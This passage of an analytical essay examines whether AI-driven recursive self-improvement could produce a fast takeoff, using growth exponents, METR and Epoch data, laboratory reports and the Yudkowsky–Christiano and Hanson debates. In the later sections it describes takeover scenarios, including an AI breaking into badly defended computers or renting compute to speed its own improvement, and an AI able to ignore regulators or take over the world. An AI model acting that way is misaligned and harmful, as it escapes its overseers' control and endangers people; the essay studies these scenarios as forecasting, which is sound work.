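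Real observers know less than the theorem assumes. Li and colleagues suggest, without a proof, that an observer who does not know the starting rate needs about 1.59 times as many improvements. In the example with 30 doublings, that means 48 doublings, or a rise of more than a hundred trillionfold. Not knowing ε is a worse problem. For any fixed number of improvements, some positive ε is small enough to look like steady growth, so the observer has to choose the smallest ε worth detecting. The theorem also assumes a single decision, and an observer who repeats the test after every improvement will raise more false alarms. Finally, it assumes that any acceleration began with the first recorded improvement, but laboratories are automating their research gradually.

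Observers also do not see improvements arrive one by one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, sorted into 372 families of related results. A day later, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. An observer could have counted 722 new ideas, 372, or some smaller number that mathematicians eventually judged important.

### Curves that bend without feedback

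Growth can speed up simply because laboratories spend more. Suppose people do all the research, r is 0.8, and research effort has been doubling every year. Software efficiency then grows 1.7-fold a year. If effort starts to quadruple every year, efficiency growth gradually rises to threefold a year. During that rise, a logarithmic plot of efficiency bends upwards, as it would in a supercritical process. The ideal observer, who considers only two explanations, would probably choose the wrong one.

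The opposite mistake is also possible. If the supply of chips grew more slowly just as AI began to contribute more to research, the two effects could cancel, and the curve would stay straight even though the feedback had strengthened.

Subtracting the effect of inputs from a progress curve is difficult because some inputs are part of the feedback loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The extra computing power would have added to research even if the agents had not improved, but OpenAI presumably gave it to them because they had become more useful. Subtracting this growth therefore removes part of the feedback, while leaving it in counts the effect of extra chips as feedback.

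### What a short stretch of curve leaves open

Even a perfect measurement of the growth exponent applies only to the levels of A that have occurred so far. Ord points out that whether a process has a singularity depends on how dA/dt behaves at every level of A. Two processes could have identical records, with an exponent of 1.39, until A has grown a thousandfold. If the first then kept that exponent and the second's dropped to 0.9, only the first would reach a singularity.

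Ord still counts an exponent above one over some range as evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below one as evidence against it. He also suggests looking at whether the exponent is rising or falling, and at how far the generation time could shrink. His objection matters most for forecasts of a singularity. An exponent measured over the last tenfold improvement is much more relevant to a forecast of the next one, because that forecast extends only a little beyond the data.

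### Measures that can become infinite harmlessly

The choice of scale affects what a curve seems to show. Ord's example is chess, where researchers often describe computer progress as linear because the programs' Elo ratings rise steadily. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year is therefore also improving exponentially, since its odds against a fixed opponent rise by a third every year.

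A singularity can be a product of the measure, even though it survives a change to a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a system fails at 10 tasks in every 100, and that engineers reduce this by one failure a month. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten, when the system stops making mistakes on those tasks. This curve fits the growth equation exactly, with an exponent of 2, although the example involves no feedback.

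Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the coordinates and not from the black hole itself.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Ord notes that it resembles the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks METR tests, and a system could reach that while still being poor at learning new skills or having original ideas. A singularity in the time horizon would therefore not be an intelligence explosion.

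The series is still the best-known record of recent progress, and it has steepened. METR's January 2026 revision (METR, 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period since 2019 but at 89 days since 2024. The revised points also lie slightly further from a straight line on a logarithmic scale than the old ones did. METR later corrected a modelling error that had inflated the values for recent models by up to a quarter, but that is only about a third of a doubling, so it does not explain the steepening.

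A shortening doubling time could come from hyperbolic growth or from exponential growth that switched to a faster rate around 2024. The dispute over economic history involves the same ambiguity. One possible cause of a single switch is that laboratories were moving much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. That shift can speed up progress for a while, but once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total computing power, the amount spent on it can grow only as fast as the total.

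The faster stretch is also short, with only about eight doublings from the start of 2024 to the revision at an 89-day doubling time. Even the ideal observer needs nine improvements to recognise an ε of 0.39, so eight doublings are too few if each counts as one improvement, which is a crude assumption.

Newer models will not extend the series much, because METR has few tasks left that are hard enough to measure them. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. The longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and METR considers estimates above that unreliable. It gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR may also measure a model some time after its release, or not at all, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the results.

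A simple model shows why long horizons are hard to measure. Suppose a system has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. It completes 84 per cent of 16-hour tasks if its horizon is 64 hours, and 92 per cent if its horizon is 128 hours. In a test with 20 such tasks, that is a difference between about 17 successes and about 18. Chance could easily hide a sharp acceleration in this range, and it could also produce the appearance of one.

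### Epoch's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so it does not saturate when a single benchmark does. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth was slower before the spring of 2024 and has been nearly linear since.

Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of this index, so each point multiplies capability by about 2.7, and a straight line on the index means exponential growth, with a growth exponent of 1. If the index itself were the measure of capability, the same line would mean linear growth, with an exponent of 0. The proportional growth rate does not rise in either case.

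The index has recently risen about as fast as we would expect from growth in inputs. Cunningham and colleagues find that it rises by about 6.5 points when training computing power grows by a factor of 2.7, or 4.5 points per doubling. Training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 9 to 10 points. If software efficiency also triples every year and has the same effect as extra computing power, it adds another 7. The total of 16 or 17 points a year is slightly above the actual 14.

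This check is rough because larger models also tend to be newer, so the figure of 6.5 may include some of the effect of better algorithms as well as that of computing power. But it does indicate how large a change to look for. If AI doubled the speed of software progress, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the index would rise by about 7 more points a year. A change that large should become visible within a year or so. A speed-up of 10 per cent would be very hard to see, because it would add less than a point a year.

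### What laboratories report about their own research

Laboratories have better records of how they use AI than anyone outside, and their figures have risen steeply. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company's coding agent appeared. The company's engineers now merge about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. By Anthropic's own ratings, made partly with its models, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

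None of these figures measures research progress. Lines of code are easy to produce in quantity, and a share of the work can't exceed 100 per cent, so the share has to level off even if progress keeps accelerating. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" for AI that can build its own successor, which a laboratory could achieve with r still below 1.

Steep rises can also have ordinary causes. At OpenAI, the median researcher spent about $150 a day on coding agents in June and July 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that staff had gained access to a new model, later released as GPT-6 Astra. A curve fitted to those months would suggest explosive growth in spending, though the rise may have come from access to a single new model.

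The capability index offers a partial check on the larger claims. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If research effort had quadrupled and λ were ½, discoveries would arrive twice as fast and the index would rise by those 7 extra points a year. No such change has appeared since September 2024. The engineers may have overestimated the effect, coding may be a small part of research, or the models built with this help may have come out too late to affect the trend.

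Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold speed-up in progress that it could attribute to AI. This is useful evidence about the present pace, but it is little help in estimating the exponent under full automation. The growth rate doubles after 1/ε doublings of A, so if A doubled three times under fully automated research and the growth rate had not yet doubled, ε would be below a third. That bound can't be applied while people still do much of the research.

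### Is the feedback self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues make the most direct attempt to answer this question. In their model, the loop is self-sustaining if r × p × q exceeds one, where r links research effort to software efficiency, p links software efficiency to capability, and q links capability to research effort. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. With capability defined as the exponential of Epoch's index, p is 6.5. q must therefore be above 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

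For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Under these assumptions, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. It assumes that AI did not make engineers more productive at the start of this period, since the evidence then was inconclusive and one influential study found that AI slowed them down. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by 9 per cent. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high, and more productive engineers do not raise research output by the same amount, because research also needs experiments. It concludes that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining.

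The conclusion depends on both r and the productivity figure. The table gives the product r × p × q for three estimates of software progress that the authors cite, assuming research effort triples every year. The twofold row uses the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers.

| Productivity gain from AI | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
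| 4 times | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one of the six combinations is above the threshold, and it uses the highest figure for both quantities. The evidence therefore favours the paper's conclusion but does not rule out the alternative. The tenfold estimate covers all the software used to make a model, while the lower two cover only the first stage of training.

A more serious weakness is that 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the effect has probably been rising. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as productive after the first 8 points and 4 times as productive after all 16, productivity rose by about 5 per cent a point in the first half and 13 per cent a point in the second, and the second figure is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing and do not exclude a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In METR's note on the paper, two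 of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Evidence that would be more informative

A randomised trial could measure q by comparing research teams that use different models, but the number of teams needed would depend heavily on which models it compared. Suppose that the output of similar teams typically varies by about 50 per cent. A trial of two models one point apart would need about 1,200 teams in each group to distinguish an effect of 9 per cent per point from one at the threshold, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If the models were eight points apart, about 19 teams in each group would be enough, but the trial would average the effect over all eight points and so could miss a recent increase.

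Measured generation times would help show whether a singularity is possible and when the effects of feedback should appear. If it takes nine months to go from starting one model to using it for research on the next, a model that started helping researchers in the summer of 2026 would mainly affect models that appear in 2027. A progress curve that stayed straight through the end of 2026 would therefore be weak evidence against feedback.

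Burtsev recommends estimating the feedback gain and the rising difficulty separately, over successive development cycles. A laboratory could do this by giving two generations of AI system the same task with the same chips and the same amount of time. Each system would try to improve two versions of the training software, last year's and this year's. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

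| | Gain on last year's software | Gain on this year's software |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's AI system | 10% | 8% |
| This year's AI system | 14% | 11.2% |

Each AI system finds a fifth less to improve in the newer software than in the older software, which measures how much harder progress has become. The newer system finds two-fifths more to improve than the older system does in the same software, which measures the gain from better AI. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is about 1.5 times the added difficulty, so the loop would be above the threshold of 1. If half of that logarithmic gain disappeared in testing and deployment, the ratio would fall to 0.75 and the loop would be below the threshold. Both AI systems would need the same amount of training computing power, because otherwise the test would count the effect of extra chips as feedback.

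A small language model would make such a test affordable. The training time needed to match GPT-2, which was released in 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026, so there is a long record of improvements to compare with. But agents may find the easy gains first and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. The older software should therefore be a version that earlier agents have already tried to improve. Otherwise, the first system will look much better than it is. The laboratory would also have to repeat the test on larger models, since many of the most valuable improvements so far have had little effect on small ones.

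## Does the threshold decide between slow and fast takeoff?

A supercritical exponent doesn't necessarily imply fast takeoff, nor a subcritical one slow takeoff. Yudkowsky argued for a link along these lines in a 2008 blog post, *Hard Takeoff*. He wrote that once an AI system improves the process that produces its own improvements, progress should either peter out or explode, and that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would let it through the "soft takeoff keyhole" in between.

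The sign of ε doesn't determine whether takeoff is slow or fast, because a supercritical process can take decades and a subcritical one can take months. Most of the well-known disagreements about takeoff are about something other than the exponent.

### Christiano's measure

Most later writers use the definition of slow takeoff from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. World output now takes roughly 20 years to double, so growth would have to speed up a lot before either test applies.

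Suppose that world output follows a smooth power law with a positive ε. A doubling that starts when a time τ remains before the singularity lasts τ(1 − 2^(−ε)), so doublings get steadily shorter. The four-year doubling ends when 4/(2^ε − 1) years remain, and the first one-year doubling begins when 2^ε/(2^ε − 1) years remain. The four-year doubling therefore ends first if

2^ε < 4, or ε < 2

Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, so at ε = 2 a four-year doubling is followed immediately by a one-year doubling. The condition is the same for the eight-year and two-year pair, because that ratio is also four.

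| ε for world output | Doubling after the four-year one | First one-year doubling begins | Singularity, after the four-year doubling ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 2.7 years | 5.3 years after the four-year one ends | 8.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years after | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 8 months after | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 1 year | at the same moment | 16 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 7 months before | 7 months |

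Hyperbolic growth therefore counts as slow takeoff for any ε between 0 and 2. That range includes Roodman's 0.56 for world output and Kremer's 1 for population. If the economy returned to its old accelerating path, takeoff would be slow by this measure, even if that path led to a singularity.

The result depends on what "before" means. When AI Impacts, a research group, checked historical output against the measure, it required the longer doubling to be complete before the shorter one begins. This section uses the same reading. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano writes of the economy doubling over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. That wording would also allow a looser reading, in which the four-year doubling only has to finish first. But any economy that grows continuously passes the looser test. If output doubles in the last year of a four-year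 interval, it has more than doubled over the whole interval, so some four-year doubling must have ended earlier. The looser test therefore can't distinguish slow from fast takeoff when growth is continuous, so the stricter reading must be the right one.

Christiano's own forecast passes the test for slow takeoff. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double at each stage since the year 1, starting with 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. Each doubling on the list took at least about a third as long as the one before. He then sketches a future in which doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, though he had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. In the four years before the one-year doubling, output would grow about 2.6-fold, more than the doubling the test requires.

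A commenter on that post disagreed about the exponent. Output had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6 to about 3.5 per cent a year, and the commenter thought growth might already have peaked. If ε were 1, three doublings should have raised the growth rate eightfold. Christiano thought forty years of slow growth were weak evidence against a much longer acceleration, especially if AI takes over the work. The historical record and studies of research productivity are relevant to this disagreement but don't resolve it.

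Under a smooth power law, if ε is zero or negative, an economy growing at today's rate never doubles in one year, so there is no takeoff by this measure. If ε is positive, takeoff is fast when ε exceeds 2 and slow otherwise. The threshold of 2 applies only to world output. It isn't comparable with the 0.39 that Li and colleagues use for AI software, because rescaling a quantity changes the size of its ε, and software that doubles every 4.5 months is already growing much faster than one doubling a year.

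World output may not follow a power law. A comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100 per cent of human output. With some ordinary human growth, this is enough to double total output, so takeoff is slow.

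If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is half of human output. Over the previous four years, AI has increased the total by only about 50 per cent, so takeoff is fast. AI output grows exponentially in both cases, so its ε is zero in both, and the cases differ only in g.

### Fast below the threshold

A subcritical process can also outpace a supercritical one in AI software. If full automation makes research ten times faster at the start, so that g jumps from 0.154 to 1.54 a month, a subcritical process with ε = −0.1 raises software efficiency a thousandfold in 6.5 months. A supercritical process with ε = 0.39 and no such speed-up takes 15.5 months. The table applies the formula for reaching a finite target to several speed-ups.

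| ε | Months to a thousandfold rise, no speed-up | Threefold speed-up | Tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 65 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 45 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 11 | 3.2 |
| 0.39 | 15.5 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

If automation speeds up the process at −0.1 by a little over four times, it reaches the thousandfold rise as quickly as the process at 0.39. Its growth rate halves along the way, so an observer who looked only at the trend in doubling times would conclude that its growth was fading, even though it would still be growing about twice as fast as before automation.

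The supercritical process catches up with the tenfold case after about 16.5 months, when both have grown roughly 300,000-fold. If software hits a hard limit before then, the supercritical process never takes the lead. For any growth target below roughly 300,000-fold, the one-off speed-up matters more than the sign of ε.

Ord argues that a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape. AI companies would make a decade's worth of human-only progress each year. A rival six months behind the leader would trail by what used to be five years of progress, which makes it more likely that one developer ends up far ahead of everyone else. The median initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulations was eightfold, so a factor of ten is not an extreme assumption, although their estimate rests partly on a very small survey.

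### How wide is the keyhole?

We can use these numbers to check Yudkowsky's "keyhole" claim, that only a narrow range of values gives a soft takeoff. Suppose a soft takeoff means that software efficiency takes between two and ten years to rise a thousandfold. With g at 0.154 a month, any ε from about −0.25 to 0.20 gives a soft takeoff, and the critical value is near the middle of that range. Under the distribution of r in Li and colleagues' worked example, the chance of landing in the range is about 41 per cent, so it is not narrow.

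With a tenfold speed-up, the chance that a thousandfold rise takes between two and ten years drops to about 1 per cent, and nearly all the remaining probability is on less than two years. A rise lasting two to ten years is therefore much more likely if the loop starts at about the pace of human research than if it starts much faster.

Yudkowsky's own explanation fits this better than the slogan does. Replying to a commenter, he summarized his analysis as the claim that an AI system would miss the human timescale, because most possible speeds are far slower or far faster than the ones people are used to, just as most places in the universe are much too hot or too cold to live in. He also counted an AI system as flatlined if it would need another fifty years to carry out the improvements it had already identified, even if it would explode eventually. For practical purposes, then, he was classifying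 processes by speed, and a supercritical process could count as slow.

The commenter objected to his argument because the starting speed is constrained. People do all the early work on AI, so the system is tied to the human timescale when the loop begins. His argument would be strong if the starting speed could be anything.

### Does AI overtake people at human speed?

Christiano developed this objection in a long exchange with Yudkowsky about *Takeoff speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They spent much of it unable to agree on what would count as a prediction, but their disagreement about starting speed is clear.

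Christiano expects AI systems to get better at AI research gradually. People do most of the work while AI is much slower than they are. AI takes over when it contributes about as much as people do, and at that point the two together make progress about twice as fast as people alone. It might then take six months for the pace to double again, then three months, and so on. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, when it could have done so earlier, while doubling still took a year. If one system could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and the earlier system would have started the explosion.

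This is a supercritical forecast, with ε at 1 and a small initial speed-up. Research goes from twice to ten times the human pace in less than ten months, and the singularity would follow about two and a half months later. Christiano's takeoff still counts as slow because he thinks AI will already have transformed the economy by then.

Yudkowsky replied that gradual improvement in the system need not mean gradual improvement in results. He pointed out that a neutron multiplication factor of 1.001 leads to hugely different behaviour from one of 0.999. That is true, but the difference takes time to appear. The number of neutrons takes 693 rounds to double at 1.001 or to halve at 0.999. In a bomb or a badly run reactor, 693 rounds take a fraction of a second. If each round is a generation of AI that takes six months to build, they take almost 350 years.

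The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's view only if the rounds are very short or the factor soon rises well above 1.001, and he expects both. An AI system that could read and edit its own code would not need to wait for a laboratory's release schedule, and its first few improvements might raise the factor greatly.

He had described another route in *Hard Takeoff*. An AI system that is improving slowly might suddenly gain far more computing power by breaking into badly defended computers or renting others with money it has earned. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve ten times faster, which corresponds to a λ of ¼. He also thought that the added computing power could turn a subcritical process into a supercritical one, as adding uranium does in a reactor.

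In the plain growth equation, extra chips can't push the growth exponent past one, because they raise c and leave ε unchanged. They can if people still do part of the research. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and AI supplies half of all research labour. A 1 per cent rise in software efficiency then adds only half a per cent to research labour, and the growth exponent is 0.9. Ten times as many chips would raise AI's share of the labour to ten-elevenths and the exponent to about 1.15. In this example, though, the extra chips would only make the exponent pass one sooner, because it would have done so anyway once software efficiency had doubled.

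Christiano also allows for a sudden start. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day began to. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary of the debate, reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

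This part of the dispute is about g at the handover, which laboratories could observe. If Christiano is right, there should be some months in which AI roughly doubles the pace of research before anything more dramatic happens. A jump from no measurable effect to a tenfold speed-up between one model and the next would favour Yudkowsky. So far AI has taken over AI research in stages, judging by Anthropic's ratings of how much of the work Claude leads. That is more like the path Christiano described, although the ratings rose steeply within six months and don't measure the pace of discovery.

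### Could returns jump?

Everything so far assumes that the same equation holds throughout. Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that it may not. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, and evolution had relatively little time to make them differ. Yet humans have a vastly greater impact on the world. He concludes that some small changes in the design of a mind enormously increase what it can do, and that AI developers could stumble on one.

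This means that dA/dt could follow a gentle power law up to some level of A and then jump to a hundred times its previous value. No measurement below that level would reveal the jump, so the exponent could be 0.9 throughout the recorded past and takeoff could still be very fast.

Christiano answered in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness, and a trait that is not being optimised can change abruptly when it happens to become valuable. AI companies optimise directly for usefulness, so they should gain the benefits of general intelligence earlier and in smaller steps. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. It gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution without showing that the returns in AI are smooth, and the human case at least proves that the large gain exists.

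Both points seem right, so the human case is fairly weak evidence on timing. It is a single example, and as Yudkowsky himself noted in 2008, the difference between chimpanzees and humans could come from many small changes rather than one final change.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the history of technology, which provides more useful evidence. Yudkowsky listed AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin as cases where no earlier version with most of the ideas had even a tenth of the effect. Christiano replied that programs improve abruptly when a large laboratory enters a field that only a few individuals had worked on. He expected such jumps to be much rarer at the forefront of an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars of research behind it, because people would already have found the easy gains. A proper test would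 compare jumps in performance with earlier spending in the same field. If jumps were just as common in heavily funded fields, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's view.

The two also disagree about how AI will affect the economy. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep AI from raising output much, so he expects world output to stay on trend until an AI system is powerful enough to ignore the regulators, at which point he thinks everyone dies. That takeoff is fast by Christiano's measure, but partly for reasons unrelated to how AI improves AI. A country that banned AI from most jobs would make a takeoff look faster by this measure, because the ban would prevent the four-year doubling.

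A measure based on what AI could do avoids this problem. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined takeoff speed by the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The same events can be slow by one measure and fast by the other, so part of the argument about slow and fast takeoff is about how quickly people will adopt AI.

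### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord also disputes the equation, but his minimum generation time makes growth less extreme. He thinks the more likely outcome is faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity.

For most of a takeoff, growth with a floor on the generation time would be hard to tell apart from Christiano's hyperbola. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles A and that the first three generations take 12, 6 and 3 months, as in the hyperbolic case. After 21 months, A has risen eightfold with or without a three-month floor. A thousandfold rise takes 42 months with that floor and just under 24 without it. A one-week floor would hardly delay the thousandfold rise.

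Ord and Christiano could therefore agree about ε in the early stages and about the first few doublings, but still disagree about whether a singularity exists. Measuring the exponent would not settle this disagreement. If generation times stopped falling while AI did a growing share of the work, that would be evidence for Ord's view.

### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether generally intelligent AI systems would be able to improve themselves very quickly. Hanson accepted that AI might one day do nearly all mental work and greatly speed up economic growth. He found it much harder to believe that the self-improvement loop would produce a *local* explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world.

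If such a project started with a thousandth of the world's productive capacity, it would have to double its capacity about ten times, or once every three days, to match the rest of the world within a month. Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at 15 years.

He asks where one project would get such an advantage. He argues that intelligence is an average over many mental tasks, each dependent on many separate pieces of software, so there is no single place to improve it. The rest of the world is also improving these kinds of software and selling the results. Better tools for writing software would help everyone who could buy them. A project that kept its tools secret would prevent rivals from catching up, but it would lose the income it needed to grow and would have to make all the improvements that other firms get by trading with each other.

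Hanson's argument against a local explosion is compatible with a growth exponent well above one. In Burtsev's simulated laboratories, a group that shared its results could be supercritical even when no member was. If AI research works like that, the whole economy could go through a hyperbolic takeoff even though each company would slow down if it worked alone. Hanson expects another exponential phase rather than a hyperbola, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

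Yudkowsky rejects the view that intelligence is a large collection of parts. A machine with a general ability to learn could improve at many tasks at once, and he cited GPT-3 as a system more general than Hanson's view had led people to expect. Large language models have since succeeded at very different tasks, which supports him. But their success doesn't show that one project would get far ahead of the rest, because several companies learned to build such models within a few years of one another.

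The evidence on research productivity is also mixed. If a few designs account for much of the measured gain in training efficiency, Hanson underestimated how much a single idea can matter. But those ideas spread between laboratories, so any estimate of r for one company must account for how much it borrows from outside.

Evidence against Hanson's view would be a laboratory that stopped sharing its research, kept its best models for internal use and still pulled steadily further ahead with no larger share of the world's chips. If its lead shrank once it was cut off from outside ideas and customers, the feedback loop would extend beyond one company, and the exponent that mattered for takeoff would be that of the whole industry.
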